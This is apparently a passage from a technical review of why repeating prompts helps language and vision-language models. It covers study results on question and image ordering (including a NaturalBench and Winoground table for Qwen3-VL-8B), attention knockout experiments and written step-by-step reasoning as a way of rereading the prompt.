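Repeating the whole prompt seems to help in practice. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, tested Gemini, GPT, Claude and DeepSeek models. Without written reasoning, the models did better with the repeated prompt in 47 of 70 comparisons and worse in none. With reasoning, the effect was neutral to slightly positive. *Asking Again and Again* (2024) found no effect from repeating only the question on three sets of questions, including HotPotQA, which requires information from more than one passage. The benefit may come from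 the second copy of the facts, but the two studies also used different tests.

*Ask Twice, Look Twice* (Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues, 2026), a study of models that process images, has better controls. It varies the order of the image and the question. The table gives results for Qwen3-VL-8B on two tests that group related questions and count a group as correct only if the model answers every question in it correctly.

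| Order of the prompt | NaturalBench | Winoground |
|---|---|---|
| question, image | 27.0% | 22.3% |
| image, question | 35.1% | 31.8% |
| question, image, question | 35.0% | 37.5% |
| image, question, image, question | 37.4% | 40.3% |

Extra computation doesn't explain the gain from repeating the question. On NaturalBench, adding up to 120 padding tokens to the question-first prompt left the score at about 27%, and adding copies of the image raised it only to 28%. Replacing the repeated question with a short cue gave 29.2%.

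It is less clear why repeating the image helps further. Abhinandan and colleagues note that every part of the second image can attend to the whole first image. But the order question, image, question, image also allows this, and it scored only 35.4% on NaturalBench. Adding another question at the end didn't help. They conclude that the repeated parts have to follow the image-first order familiar from training. Gemma-3-27B also improved on Winoground when they repeated both the image and the question, although its layers already let all parts of an image attend to one another.

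In attention knockout experiments on prompts with one image and one question, the final position relied on direct attention to whichever came last. With the question last, blocking the final position's attention to the question lowered accuracy by 5.6 points, while blocking its attention to the image had no effect. With the question first, blocking its attention to the image lowered accuracy by 9.6 points, while blocking its attention to the question had no significant effect. When the question comes last, its tokens can attend to the image, so the final position doesn't need to do so directly. The researchers blocked attention in all layers at once, so the results don't show how late in the model this attention matters.

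### Writing out the steps

Once a model has written "Ann's boss is Bea", every layer of the next pass can use "Bea" to find the sentence about Bea's boss. The model can answer a ten-hop question with ten lookups spread over ten or more passes, so no single pass needs enough layers to follow the whole chain.

Saunshi and colleagues describe written reasoning as a loop that produces one token per pass, and they prove that a looped model can simulate $T$ written steps with $T$ loops. But a loop updates the states at every token, including those in the prompt, while writing leaves the prompt's states unchanged. If the model didn't already have Cy when it wrote "Bea", it has to retrieve Cy from the prompt while processing a new token. This is rereading guided by an intermediate result, but it can happen in the lower or middle layers.

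Written reasoning helped in the MuSiQue test by Jan and colleagues, but that was a test of stored facts, so the improvement doesn't show that the model returned to facts in its prompt. When Abhinandan and colleagues added written reasoning to prompts with the question before and after the image, the NaturalBench score fell from 35.0% to 33.2%. NaturalBench questions are about what an image shows, and most probably don't require a chain of lookups.

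A test with Ann and Bea could separate the effect of rereading from that of extra computation. The experimenter would replace Bea with Dee in the model's written step instead of in a hidden state. If the model then names Dee's boss, the written name determines what it looks up. Replacing the step with an equal number of meaningless tokens would control for the extra computation. Blocking the new tokens from attending to the original facts, and to any copies in the model's own text, would show whether the model still needs those facts. Leviathan and colleagues observe that reasoning models often learn to repeat parts of the user's request, which may be why repeating the prompt adds so little for these models.
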